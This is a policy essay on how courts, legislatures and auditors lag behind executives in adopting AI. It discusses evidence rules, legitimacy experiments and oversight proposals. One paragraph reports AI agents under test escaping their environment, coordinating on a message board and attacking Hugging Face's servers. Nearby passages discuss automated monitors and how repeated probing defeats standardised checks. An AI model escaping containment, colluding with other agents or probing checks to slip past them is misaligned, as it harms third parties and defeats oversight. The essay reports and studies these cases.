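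A committee of judges and lawyers has studied the problem since 2023. In August 2025 it published a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability test to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, but in May 2026 it decided not to proceed for now. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that some commenters saw no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said the problem was already occurring in criminal cases. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee's new draft covers only artificial intelligence, normally requires an expert to explain how the system works, and requires the party using the evidence to give notice.

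Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. That means mid-2029 at the earliest, about six years after the committee started work. Even that may be optimistic, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The committee is also considering how to handle *deepfakes*, convincing fabrications made with AI. Normally a recording needs only enough support to suggest that it is genuine, such as a witness who says it is. Under the current draft, described in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), someone who claims that AI fabricated a recording would first have to offer evidence, such as missing file data or inconsistent timestamps. This would protect courts from people who call every damaging video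 a fake without evidence. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the recording is more likely than not authentic.

Nobody knows how much harm the delay does. Only 15 of 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen anyone challenge evidence as a deepfake, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). That figure excludes undetected fakes. Brinsa recounts a Texas case in which an informant gave the government a fabricated recording that led to an indictment. The committee heard about the case only because one judge mentioned it in the survey, and nobody has established that AI produced the recording.

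Judges can still exclude unreliable evidence under the existing rules, so defendants have some protection even without a special rule. But the committee has to publish its drafts and consider comments, while police and prosecutors can start using a new AI system as soon as they buy it.

### Legislatures

Legislatures worry less about whether members decide personally, because members already rely on staff and lobbyists to write their bills. In the United States, the House of Representatives banned staff from using Microsoft's Copilot in March 2024 because it might leak data. Eighteen months later it announced a one-year trial of a more secure version for up to 6,000 staff. The Senate approved Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini for official work in March 2026. Schneier and Sanders recount that a fifth of staff in American state legislatures said they used AI by the end of 2024, and another two-fifths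 were considering it.

In a worldwide 2024 survey by the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, roughly 30 percent of the chambers that responded used some form of AI. The union's guidelines, published that December, advise parliaments to start with small, low-risk projects and keep people in control. Italy's Chamber of Deputies, which has gone further than most, presented three tools in July 2025: one for staff who research legislation, one that helps members write amendments, and a chatbot the public can use to find out what deputies are doing.

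These tools mostly help parliaments make laws rather than check governments. An amendment-writing tool could let an opposition party propose detailed changes to a ministry's bill without a large staff, but it would do little to get a reluctant minister to hand over documents. Members may also fail to check the drafts. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, passed an ordinance about stolen water meters and learned only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it.

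Executive branches are also building AI tools for lawmaking. The French government developed a model that summarises amendments, which helps ministries respond to them faster. In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates created an office to draft, review and update laws with AI, and predicted that this would make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster. The country's Federal National Council, its nearest equivalent to a parliament, mostly advises the government, so nearly all of the benefit would go to the executive. The 70 percent figure is a forecast, and American officials' predictions about AI-written regulations turned out to be far too optimistic.

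### Why North Carolina's executive acted first

Legislatures also decide what people can do when a government uses AI on them. Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) studied this in North Carolina in *Between Niti and Nyaya*. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council, an advisory body, and examined 49 policy documents from 19 states.

The executive moved quickly to oversee state agencies' use of AI. In August 2025, a state framework directed agencies to keep a list of their AI systems and notify people the systems might affect. The next month, the governor ordered each cabinet agency to set up a team to oversee its AI. A roadmap with 25 recommendations followed in July 2026. But the framework states that it creates no enforceable right, so a person can't go to court because an agency failed to notify them. As of September 2026, ways to challenge or correct an AI-assisted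 decision were still only recommendations.

Two bills with enforcement powers had meanwhile stalled. House Bill 934 last received a committee's approval in May 2025, and Senate Bill 735 had been in a budget committee since that March. Neither would have filled the gap in oversight of state agencies, because the first deals mainly with people who make deepfakes and the second with companies that develop AI. The legislature had also made AI-generated sexual images of children a crime. So it had focused mostly on private wrongdoers, leaving the state's own agencies to supervise themselves.

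The interviews suggest several reasons for this order of events. An executive can tell its own agencies to keep an inventory, but only the legislature can give people a new right to sue. A statute also has to survive challenges in court, and its drafters must define terms such as "high-risk data", which one council member remembered as difficult. An existing office can keep an inventory, but a complaints process needs staff with the authority to resolve complaints. Council members also wanted something visible soon, to build public trust, and people see the value of a right to correction only after someone has been harmed.

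These reasons have little to do with AI. The two bills were already written, so a drafting tool would not have moved them out of committee. This gives less reason to hope that legislatures can keep up by adopting AI, at least when disagreement or lack of interest causes the delay.

Under older protections, people in North Carolina who are refused public assistance can ask for a county hearing, then a state hearing, and then go to court. But they have little reason to question the software if nobody told them about it. Gaikwad and colleagues use the term "legitimacy before protection" for the danger that the public may come to trust a government because it publishes lists and plans, before anyone can enforce the promises in them.

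The study covers one state and nine people who helped shape its policy. They may prefer to blame a shortage of staff because that is more flattering than the influence of technology companies, although one of them warned about that influence. The researchers could not rule out either explanation. Several of the roadmap's deadlines fall in late 2026 and 2027, when it should become clearer whether the missing protections were scheduled for later or dropped.

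Promises from an executive branch are also easier to withdraw. In 2024 a federal memorandum told American agencies to notify people about certain uses of AI and let them opt out. The memorandum that replaced it in April 2025 dropped both requirements but kept the inventories and the right to appeal.

### Audit offices

Audit offices have published more about other organisations' AI than about their own. The US Government Accountability Office issued a framework for auditing AI systems in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and has since been developing Project Galileo, a language model tool for searching its past reports. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems across the central government and found that agencies had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. The court used the slow, traditional method of asking each organisation what it used, and gave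 parliament a list that no ministry had.

The use of AI by Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts matters more for oversight lag. Since 2017 its ALICE system has read new government tender notices every day and alerted auditors to suspicious ones. Auditors can then question a tender before officials sign the contract, instead of finding the problem in the accounts a year later, and tenders that look normal aren't delayed. ALICE works because Brazilian agencies publish their notices in a form that software can read. The court also gave its staff a chatbot, ChatTCU, in 2023.

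Auditors need to protect confidentiality at least as much as judges do, because they depend on agencies to hand over sensitive records. An agency that feared its files would end up in a public chatbot would have an excuse to refuse. There seem to be no published surveys of auditors in these offices comparable to the one of federal judges, so it is hard to know how many use AI or whether their reports come out sooner.

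### Overseers and executives compared

American courts adopted AI policies well after the executive branch did, though policy dates are weak evidence of when people started using the tools. In December 2020, the federal government told agencies to list their uses of AI. The courts' national guidance came more than four and a half years later, and courts still have no public inventory. In March 2025, DOGE staff were already using ChatGPT to sort humanities grants, four months before federal judges received any advice about the technology from their task force, but those staff had no useful rules either.

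The figures on use are no easier to compare.

| Group | Date | Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest US federal agencies | 2025 | More than three-quarters had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot | Access |
| US federal judges | December 2025 | 22% use AI daily or weekly | Judges' own reports, with a 22% response rate |
| US House staff | September 2025 | Up to 6,000 places in a trial | Planned access |
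| US state legislative staff | End of 2024 | 20% use AI | Staff members' own reports |
| Parliamentary chambers worldwide | 2024 | About 30% use AI | Chambers with any AI tool, however minor |

An employee with access to a chatbot may never use it, and a judge who uses one every week may only be looking up cases. A parliament that transcribes debates with AI counts as a user even if no member has used the software. The state legislative figure is also about two years old, a long time for this technology.

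The two sides differ more clearly in what they may do with AI than in how many of their people use it. In the humanities case, officials could adopt a chatbot's reasons for cancelling grants, but the judge reviewing the cancellations had to decide the case herself.

Judges at the conference that Bloomberg Law covered acknowledged that courts also lag behind the lawyers who appear before them in adopting AI. Government and company lawyers can therefore produce more for judges to read before the judges have much help reading it. To measure the gap, researchers would need to ask judges and agency lawyers the same questions in the same month, including how long they spent on comparable documents with and without AI.

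## Surveys and experiments: do AI-assisted judging and lawmaking keep their legitimacy?

Courts could probably decide cases much faster if judges handed more of the work to AI. But courts rely on other people to carry out their orders, and those people may be less willing to do so if AI wrote the ruling. Whether faster courts would be better at checking governments therefore depends partly on whether people still see their rulings as legitimate.

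A court has *accepted* legitimacy if people think it has the right to decide and go along with rulings they dislike. It has *deserved* legitimacy if the way it decides cases gives people good reason to accept the results. Researchers can measure accepted legitimacy with surveys, but whether a court deserves legitimacy is a matter for argument. A court can have one without the other. Dutch parents, for example, had to live with the rulings of their highest administrative court in the years it upheld the all-or-nothing rule on childcare benefits.

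Losing either kind of legitimacy would weaken a court as an overseer. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) point out in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* that a court without public support may struggle to enforce unpopular decisions. Ministers then have less to fear from ignoring its orders. If judges instead sign AI drafts they have barely read, ministers may still obey the court, but it would do little to check them.

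### Human judges and algorithms

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two experiments with Americans before ChatGPT existed. In the first, 1,710 people read about a man who was denied a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. Either a human or an algorithm made the decision, and both were described as highly competent. In some versions the man got a hearing, and in some anyone could trace how much each factor had counted. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. The second experiment used only the bail case, with 5,086 people.

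| Change to the procedure | Effect in the first experiment | Effect in the second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John gets a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| People can trace how the decision came about | +0.31 | +0.30 |

An algorithm that offers both a hearing and a traceable decision would score about the same as a human judge who offers neither, because the two gains almost exactly offset the 0.58-point loss from using an algorithm. But a hearing and a traceable decision raised human judges' ratings by about as much, so a human judge who offers both stays more than half a point ahead. This is more encouraging for tribunals that currently decide on paper without a hearing than for ordinary courts.

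In Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's study, doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness seemed to explain more of the gap than doubts about whether John had a voice or whether the decision-maker understood him. If so, the gap may shrink as people see evidence that AI decides well. Simply telling people that it does may not be enough, since the story already described the algorithm as accurate.

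### Reasons and a human signature

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) showed 4,250 people in Germany three official refusal letters, the kind of decision that courts and ombudsmen review. The letters were about an asylum seeker's transfer, a daycare place and a place on a master's course. Some were signed by an official, while others were unsigned and stated that the decision was fully automated.

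The reasons also varied. In the daycare case, one letter said only that the office had applied the "applicable regulations". A fuller letter said that the centres the mother had chosen had no free places, and another said that she could have received an offer had she considered centres further away. The table uses the researchers' estimates to compare each kind of letter with a signed refusal that gave no reasons, again on a seven-point scale.

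| Reasons in the letter | Signed by an official | Fully automated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | −0.58 |
| "Applicable regulations" only | +0.40 | −0.28 |
| General criteria | +0.34 | −0.10 |
| Why this applicant failed | +0.82 | +0.64 |
| What would have changed the result | +0.74 | +0.53 |

The signature raised ratings by about half a point when the letter gave little explanation, and by about 0.2 points when it gave reasons specific to the applicant. People rated an automated refusal with a proper explanation well above a signed refusal with none. For the university place, individual reasons almost eliminated the difference between signed and automated refusals.

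This could help a tribunal that uses AI, because a language model can write individual reasons for thousands of people. But officials also gained 0.40 points from a phrase that explained nothing, and participants could not check whether the fuller reasons were true.

### Judges who use AI

Most proposals for AI in courts leave the final decision to a human. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this arrangement with 7,651 participants, who judged decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. The gap in perceived fairness between human and AI decisions disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the human hardly scrutinised it. The researchers warn of "human-washing", where token oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate.

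The effect was complete among White and conservative participants but only partial among Black liberals. The Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), an earlier summary of the research, reports that Black participants also saw a smaller gap between human and robot courts to begin with. One possible reason is that they have less faith in human judges. Fine and her co-authors cite a survey in which 84 percent of Black adults said courts and police treated them less fairly than White people.

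The kind of decision a human is reviewing may matter. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach studied policing, school admissions and refugee placement. People rated machine predictions with a lot of human involvement as the fairest and full automation as the least fair. A quick human review may therefore reassure people more about a court than about a school office.

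Fine and her co-authors found that even AI assistance slightly lowered legitimacy scores. They asked 1,800 Americans about a judge who relied on expertise alone, on expertise and an AI tool, or entirely on the tool. Average legitimacy scores were 3.32, 3.24 and 3.14 out of 5. These differences are tiny, but most of the questions were about judges in general, and one short story could hardly change people's views of judges in general. Scores based on the words participants picked to describe what they had read fell much further, from 7.2 to 5.6 to 1.4. People seem to think much less of a judge who leaves the decision to AI, but not much less of judges as a whole.

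AI seems to bother people least when it does legal research. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, describes an experiment in which a court used research from either a human or an AI law clerk to interpret simple rules, such as a ban on sleeping in a station. Participants considered the decisions equally legitimate overall, though they showed a small bias against the AI clerk in the station case.

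### Legislators

There seems to be no comparable experiment on legislators who draft or vote with AI's help. The closest is *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which tested VoicesView, a generative AI tool that helps residents follow the public comments at city council meetings. Among its 72 participants, the share who knew their city's rule on public comments rose from 53 to 74 percent, but the share who thought commenters could influence the council barely changed, from 49 to 51 percent. The researchers had expected little change in perceived influence because the tool didn't show how members voted or whether a comment had changed anything.

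*New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) is more hopeful about lawmaking. It proposes AI platforms on which all citizens could help identify the main issues in a bill, and lists better laws and more trust among the benefits. The council study suggests that trust would depend on legislators showing what they did with citizens' contributions.

### The case for a human decision-maker

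The oldest argument for a human judge is that people have a right to be heard. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia quote the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who thought the essence of a trial was that the affected person could present evidence and arguments. A hearing is pointless if nothing said there can change the result. Newer AI models respond to arguments, and experiments by Suttle and Lillis suggest that skilful advocates sway them too easily. Fuller's argument is therefore weaker against a language model than against a fixed formula.

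Jeremy Waldron's version is harder for AI to satisfy. He argues that law respects people by treating them as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. If this respect has to come from another person, a machine cannot provide it, however good its answer, though people who mainly want the right answer quickly may not care.

Judges also have a duty to give their own reasons. Turbék, an expert on AI governance, argues that the reasoning behind every judgment must be "the judge’s own intellectual product". A judge who cannot make the argument work while writing an opinion may realise that the conclusion is wrong, but may never run into that difficulty if given a fluent draft.

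The heise online article *Artificial intelligence in court* reports the German justice ministry's position that a human must always make the final decision and answer for it personally. Higher courts can correct a judge's mistake, and other authorities can discipline serious misconduct. Engineers can correct a model too, but they did not hear the case. This argument from accountability works only if the judge had a real chance to catch the error, because otherwise the judge only takes the blame for it.

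The main argument against using AI in legislatures is about representation. Voters can't remove a language model from office as they can a member who supports a bad law. A compromise between parties also shows that representatives of different voters agreed to it, while a sensible middle course proposed by a model doesn't. But members already rely on other people to write their bills, so AI drafting seems to threaten representation mainly when members don't understand the text or, as in Porto Alegre, don't know where it came from.

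### The case for more AI

Human judges can be inconsistent, and people who lose because of it have a fair complaint. The legal scholar Anthony D'Amato argued in 1977 that computers would give the same result whatever a person's race or wealth, unless somebody programmed them to be biased. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem* explains why that exception matters for language models: those trained on past judgments inherit the biases in them and sometimes amplify them. A biased model could repeat the same injustice in every court in the country, though its bias might be easier to detect and correct than the separate prejudices of individual judges.

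The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks AI judges need only be as fair as human ones. This seems the right comparison, and it should include how long people wait for a human court. The German Association of Judges has counted more than 900,000 open cases, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German network of AI experts. While people wait for a hearing, the government may be enforcing the decision they are challenging. Many people also need more help than courts give them. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) cites research in which only 27 percent of respondents thought courts provided adequate help, while more than 70 percent favored AI in supporting roles.

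A court could try to gain some of AI's speed while keeping human hearings. The 12,000 appeals against the hypothetical benefits agency, for example, would occupy a tribunal for 240 working days. The tribunal could let AI restore payments temporarily but leave every refusal to a judge. If the AI restored 9,000 payments, the judges would hear the other 3,000 cases in 60 working days. But the agency would also need a right to a hearing, and the queue would return if it used that right in every case.

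### When AI does the research and humans decide

The usual compromise is to let AI research and summarise while a human decides. The public seems to accept this, but the two tasks aren't clearly separate, because a summary can largely determine the decision. Suppose an asylum applicant's file has 300 pages, and the AI summary says that she gave inconsistent dates but omits that the interpreter changed halfway through her interviews. The judge reads the summary, thinks carefully and refuses her claim.

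One remedy is to let both sides correct the summary before the judge relies on it. This would take a few days, but lawyers are good at finding mistakes that hurt their clients, as they did in Judge Wingate's order. An applicant without a lawyer would benefit less.

The compromise is also harder to maintain when AI helps at every stage. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence* reports that courts in Shenzhen, China, use a language model at 85 points in the judicial process, covering almost all civil and commercial cases. A judge might reasonably accept each suggestion and still issue a ruling that no human thought through as a whole.

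*Judges-in-the-loop*, an article on the EU's AI Act, explains that courts may ask judges to oversee the high-risk AI systems they use. For each output, the judge would have to decide whether to override it, disregard it or defer to it. Doing this properly would reduce the time the systems save.

### When review stops being a decision

Judges have long signed opinions that their clerks drafted, so a ruling isn't illegitimate just because the judge didn't draft it. A better test of legitimacy is whether the judge would have noticed a wrong result in the draft.

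Suppose a judge normally spends three hours reading a file and two hours writing the ruling. If AI writes the draft and the judge still reads the file, the case takes a little over three hours, so the judge works at most about 1.7 times as fast. If the judge reads only the draft, for 15 minutes, the case goes 20 times as fast. Most of that extra speed comes from not reading the file, which would have let the judge disagree with the draft. The judge could also write down a provisional view before opening the draft, which would make it harder to accept the AI's conclusion by default.

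The number of drafts a judge changes is harder to interpret. If 5 percent of 400 drafts reach the wrong result and the judge changes the result in only two, the court issues at least 18 wrong rulings. But a court doesn't know how many drafts are wrong, so it can't tell whether a judge who changes very few is missing errors or has a good model. It could check by planting errors in test files, as Beck and colleagues did with emissions figures, and counting how many the judge catches. Because of automation bias, the judge might catch few of them.

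Even without AI, a person's name on a decision is little guarantee that the person reviewed it carefully. Los Angeles court staff missed serious defects in requests for default judgments, and Michael McDonald's name appeared on letters cancelling humanities grants when DOGE had chosen which grants to cancel. The public may not demand more careful review, since even minimal review satisfied most participants in the experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues. Courts would probably have to set their own standard for real review or have legislators set one.

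### Vignettes and real disputes

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who spent a few minutes reading about a stranger's case and had no stake in how accurately or quickly it was decided. Somebody who has waited eight months for a benefit might care more about speed, and somebody facing prison might care more about the judge.

Participants also read in the stories how the court or office had reached its decision. American federal judges don't have to disclose their use of AI, so a real litigant may learn of it only by finding an invented quotation in the ruling. That discovery could damage trust far more than a calm description in a survey.

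Fairness ratings also don't measure obedience, and it is unclear how many more people would refuse to pay a fine if they rated the procedure half a point lower. These experiments asked ordinary members of the public, but when courts check governments, the party who has to comply is often a minister with a legal department. Ministers might obey an AI-assisted ruling because they fear what the next court would do, or they might use the AI as an excuse to resist.

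The results may not apply in other countries, since most participants were American or German. In *Same Words, Different Worlds*, Lim and Akdemir (2026) argue that words such as "fairness" and "transparency" mean different things in Chinese courts than in American, British and Australian ones. The same survey question could therefore measure different things in different countries.

The trial of JudgeGPT in Pakistan offers a little evidence from real disputes. The rate of appeals hardly changed, so losing parties did not visibly become less willing to accept rulings. But they may not have known that the judge had used AI. A court could test whether knowing makes a difference by telling a random half of the parties in small claims that AI had summarised their files, then comparing how many in each group appealed and how many paid on time.

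## Would equal access to AI close the gap?

Judges, legislators and agency lawyers can buy much the same AI, so one answer to oversight lag is to make sure that overseers use it as effectively as the people they check. The case for equal access is strongest when an overseer already has the documents but can't make sense of them. American judges and legislators mostly check an agency's procedure because they know less about its field than the agency does. Caputo argues that AI could let them check more of the substance of its decisions at a price they can afford.

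He imagines congressional staff questioning a system that holds the full record of every major rule. An aide could ask why the agency thinks a rule's benefits exceed its costs, and whether that still holds if officials give less weight to future harms. The system could also alert a member of Congress when an agency starts reading a phrase in a statute more broadly, so that the change isn't left for a lawsuit years later.

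AI decisions may also be easier to correct than human ones. When a court overrules one of several thousand claims examiners, the others can keep deciding cases as before. If all the examiners rely on the same AI system, a single correction to it applies to every later case.

### Caputo's three devices

Better reading tools do little for overseers if an agency kept no record of how its own AI worked. Caputo therefore proposes three changes to administrative law.

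An agency would compile a *Model and System Dossier* before relying on an AI system for rules or individual decisions. The dossier would describe what the system does, what data it uses, how often it errs for different groups and how testers tried to make it fail. The agency would also have to record whether a person reviews each output and how often reviewers overrule the system, log every change to it and name the officials responsible. Because the dossier would be part of the official record of the decision, someone who lost a benefit could argue in court that the agency had never properly tested the system.

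The *material-model-change trigger* covers updates to a model. Suppose a model approves 62 percent of 200,000 benefit claims a year, and retraining lowers that to 55 percent. The agency will then refuse 14,000 more claims a year, even though nobody has rewritten the eligibility rules. Caputo would make the agency announce such a change, explain its expected effects and update the dossier. The same would apply if the model began to rely on different evidence or to treat some groups differently. Minor updates would need only an entry in the log, while an update that in effect rewrote a rule would need the full process for amending that rule.

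Judges would then apply *deference to audit*. They would ask whether the agency had tested and monitored the model to a set standard, with independent confirmation, rather than whether the model had reasoned correctly. If the agency had done this, they would presume that the technical side of the decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests had missed.

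This puts a lot of trust in the auditors. Caputo would use audit units inside agencies, inspectors general, the GAO and a central office for the riskiest systems, perhaps at the White House budget office. Of these, only the GAO works for Congress. He also suggests a role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal unit that tests advanced models. But The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that officials told the unit in June to stop publishing its results. Judges would have little reason to defer to an auditor if the executive can stop it from publishing its findings.

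Officials can also avoid a dossier by never formally adopting a system. At the humanities endowment, Justin Fox used ChatGPT without the acting chairman's knowledge.

Caputo accepts that his scheme could become one more layer of paperwork. He writes that it succeeds only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of what overseers check. Suppose a 2,000-hour audit covers a system that makes 500,000 decisions a year. That is about 14 seconds of auditing per decision. If the developer updates the model every month and each update needs a new 2,000-hour audit, the figure rises to almost three minutes. By comparison, Los Angeles court staff spend only about four minutes reviewing a whole request for a default judgment.

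### Logs and automatic alarms

Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* focuses more on the military, intelligence agencies and police. It proposes that agencies log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records, and that software automatically flag suspicious behaviour to a court or congressional committee. It also proposes helping the GAO audit national security uses, and giving judges and legislators training, custom tools and technical advisers. Suppliers often can't do the monitoring themselves because many government contracts forbid them to retain any data, so there may be no record at all unless the government keeps a log.

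A recent incident suggests how much investigators can learn from good logs. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit about government secrecy, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research worked through about 1,300 transcripts and reconstructed how some 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on a message board and how about 700 had joined the attack. They published their findings within about six weeks. Investigators could hardly have questioned 1,200 human conspirators in that time. But METR and Redwood had the transcripts because OpenAI had invited them to investigate.

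Whether this proposal works depends heavily on the rate of false alarms, because automatic flags could easily overwhelm whoever receives them. Suppose an agency's AI takes a million actions a day, of which 100 are unlawful. The monitoring software catches 90 of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the lawful actions. The committee gets about 10,000 flags a day, and fewer than one in 100 is real. Staff who could examine 500 a day would need 20 days to get through a single day's flags, and would probably stop taking them seriously long before they finished. If the software wrongly flagged only one lawful action in 10,000, the committee would get about 190 flags a day, nearly half of them real.

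Access to the best models isn't equal now. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for AI companies to give the federal government up to 30 days of exclusive access to their most advanced models. If a company released a new model every 90 days, the government could have the newest one to itself for a third of the time. The official purpose is security, so agencies may not be using the models to draft rules, but no court or audit office has a similar arrangement. Lawfare's research agenda raises the possibility that keeping the branches in balance may require AI to improve faster in the courts and Congress than in the executive.

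### Sixty pages that nobody outside can read

In the dispute over that framework, overseers lacked information rather than tools. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models worldwide within 90 minutes. On 3 August a White House official said the framework for reviewing models before release was finished, but wouldn't reveal its contents. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text, the names of the "trusted partners" who get early access, and the legal basis for the programme. It sued on 1 September, arguing that several more models would pass through the secret process before an ordinary lawsuit ended.

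The government responded quickly to the suit and had handed over 132 pages by mid-September, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, though he thought they revealed the framework only "very partly". The group then narrowed its request. On 30 October, 84 days after the original request, the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The records are the seven-page framework, a draft executive order that bears on the legal authority, and 28 messages to AI companies about partners, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

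Some of this secrecy may be justified. The government warned of "grave damage to national security", and it had compiled the list of partners from companies' confidential customer lists. Secrecy is harder to accept for the framework, which the White House official had described in August as unclassified. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the matter.

Congress and the public can't oversee the framework because they don't have the 60 pages, which anyone could read in an afternoon without AI. AI could help outsiders write more requests for records, but an agency can refuse those too.

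### Authority, will and permitted speed

An overseer may also understand a problem but have no power to act on it. In August 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit by several states over President Trump's directives on mail-in ballots, ending an order that had blocked the directives. *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026) reports that the justices held, by six votes to three, that the states had no standing to sue because the disputed sections affected nobody "outside the executive branch". Better AI wouldn't let a judge decide a case that the plaintiffs have no standing to bring.

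Other overseers have the power to act but don't use it. Caputo concedes that AI cannot make legislators oversee agencies if they think it would hurt them politically or would rather have somebody to blame for unpopular decisions. The history of the Office of Technology Assessment supports his point. The office gave Congress non-partisan advice on science and technology from 1972 until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it.

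Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* argues for restoring the office or creating a modern equivalent, so that members of Congress don't have to rely on lobbyists and the executive branch for technical advice. Two senators, one from each party, introduced a bill to revive the office in 2023. If a committee obtained the government's tests of AI models, a new office could explain them, but it couldn't make the committee request them. Its advice would be most useful when different parties control Congress and the presidency, because members then have more reason to investigate.

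Finally, the law permits some delays that overseers cannot shorten with better tools. Amdahl's law limits how much AI can speed up a court case that consists largely of notice periods and hearings. The actor being checked also controls some of the delay. In September 2025 a campaign group asked the Commerce Department for about six months of the commerce secretary's schedule. The department estimated it would finish in June 2028, according to Public Citizen's *American Economic Liberties Project v. Department of Commerce*. AI might well clear a backlog of such requests, but the department would have to adopt it and has little reason to hurry.

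Legislators can shorten this kind of delay without any AI. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Asterisk supports, would let employees who suffer retaliation take their case to federal court if the Labor Department hasn't decided it within 180 days. This would keep an unfriendly department from stalling a case for years.

### How clear checks could help a later government

Caputo wants clearer and more uniform checks on government AI. Peterson (2026) warns in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that a later government might learn to exploit such checks. This argument is based on a mathematical model that has not been tested against data.

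In the model, a government under pressure to save money chooses how widely to use AI and how far to standardise the checks on it. Wider use requires more standardisation, because human reviewers can't examine every borderline case. The checks either pass or flag each proposed action, even though the legality of many actions is arguable. Then a new leader takes over, who may want to weaken the courts and the opposition without openly breaking the law. This leader's officials can submit a draft, see whether the checks flag it, reword it and try again.

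Suppose one draft in 10,000 would both pass the checks and do serious damage. Officials who try ten drafts at each of 200 decision points have an 18 percent chance of finding at least one such draft. With 1,000 decision points, the chance is 63 percent. The search is harder when people do the checking, because they apply the rules unevenly and may refuse or talk to a reporter. A law-following AI system might refuse plainly illegal orders, but it would be less of a safeguard against orders whose legality is arguable.

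Standard checks also make open lawbreaking easier to catch, so they push the total risk in both directions. These invented figures fit the model:

| How standardised the checks are | Chance that open abuse succeeds | Chance that quiet abuse succeeds | Chance that at least one succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slightly | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| Moderately | 10% | 16% | 24% |
| Highly | 4% | 30% | 33% |

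Moving from slight to moderate standardisation prevents much open abuse. Further standardisation has little open abuse left to prevent, but it keeps making quiet abuse easier. Peterson also finds that a later democratic government may repair only part of a risky system, because rebuilding procedures that agencies use every day is expensive.

The result depends on a large supply of arguable cases. Peterson acknowledges that if clearer rules settle most of them, the danger shrinks and may disappear. In his model, records that help outsiders see what happened always reduce the risk, and he doesn't oppose audits. The danger comes from letting insiders learn from the checks and reuse what they learn. A legislature could therefore adopt Caputo's dossier but limit how many drafts political appointees may test, separate the people who run the checks from those who carry out policy, and make bad decisions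 quick to reverse.

### Slowing the actor instead

A legislature could also leave overseers as they are and require the actor to wait before acting. A waiting period works against irreversible actions, which a faster court may still review too late.

| Rule | How it works | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting period | An action takes effect only after a fixed time | Good decisions wait as long as bad ones |
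| Automatic stay | A legal challenge suspends the action until the overseer rules | People with weak cases can object to gain time |
| Mandatory notice | The actor must tell overseers or the people affected before acting | A warning gives wrongdoers time to hide money or evidence |
| Sunset clause | A power ends on a set date unless the legislature renews it | Useful programmes lapse when legislators can't agree |

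Sunset clauses address a lack of political will better than any tool, because the power ends if legislators do nothing. The White House's new clearinghouse for software flaws, GOLD EAGLE, relies on legal protections for companies that share information. When Protect Democracy sued, those protections were due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them. An official admitted that without them the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". Congress was therefore in a strong position to demand to see the programme's terms before renewing the protections. The risk is that a divided legislature may not act on time. The same protections had already lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025.

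Delay also reduces what a government can achieve. Caputo counts the three years the EPA spent changing its limit on fine particles as a drawback of procedure, because people kept breathing the polluted air during that time. Asterisk concedes that spreading authority more widely can slow good policies as well as bad ones. Forethought worries about foreign competition and prefers safeguards that do little to slow AI adoption.

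A waiting period does the most harm in an emergency. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, so a 30-day wait before they took effect would have lasted longer than the restrictions did. The wait would have spared customers a pointless interruption if the models posed no urgent danger, but if they did, people would have kept using them for a month before officials could act. Legislators could allow immediate action in emergencies and make it expire after a week unless a court approves it, though presidents would still be tempted to call many things emergencies, as they already do.

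Delay rules also need someone to enforce them. The law required the president to give 30 days' notice before removing inspectors general, but he dismissed 17 without it.

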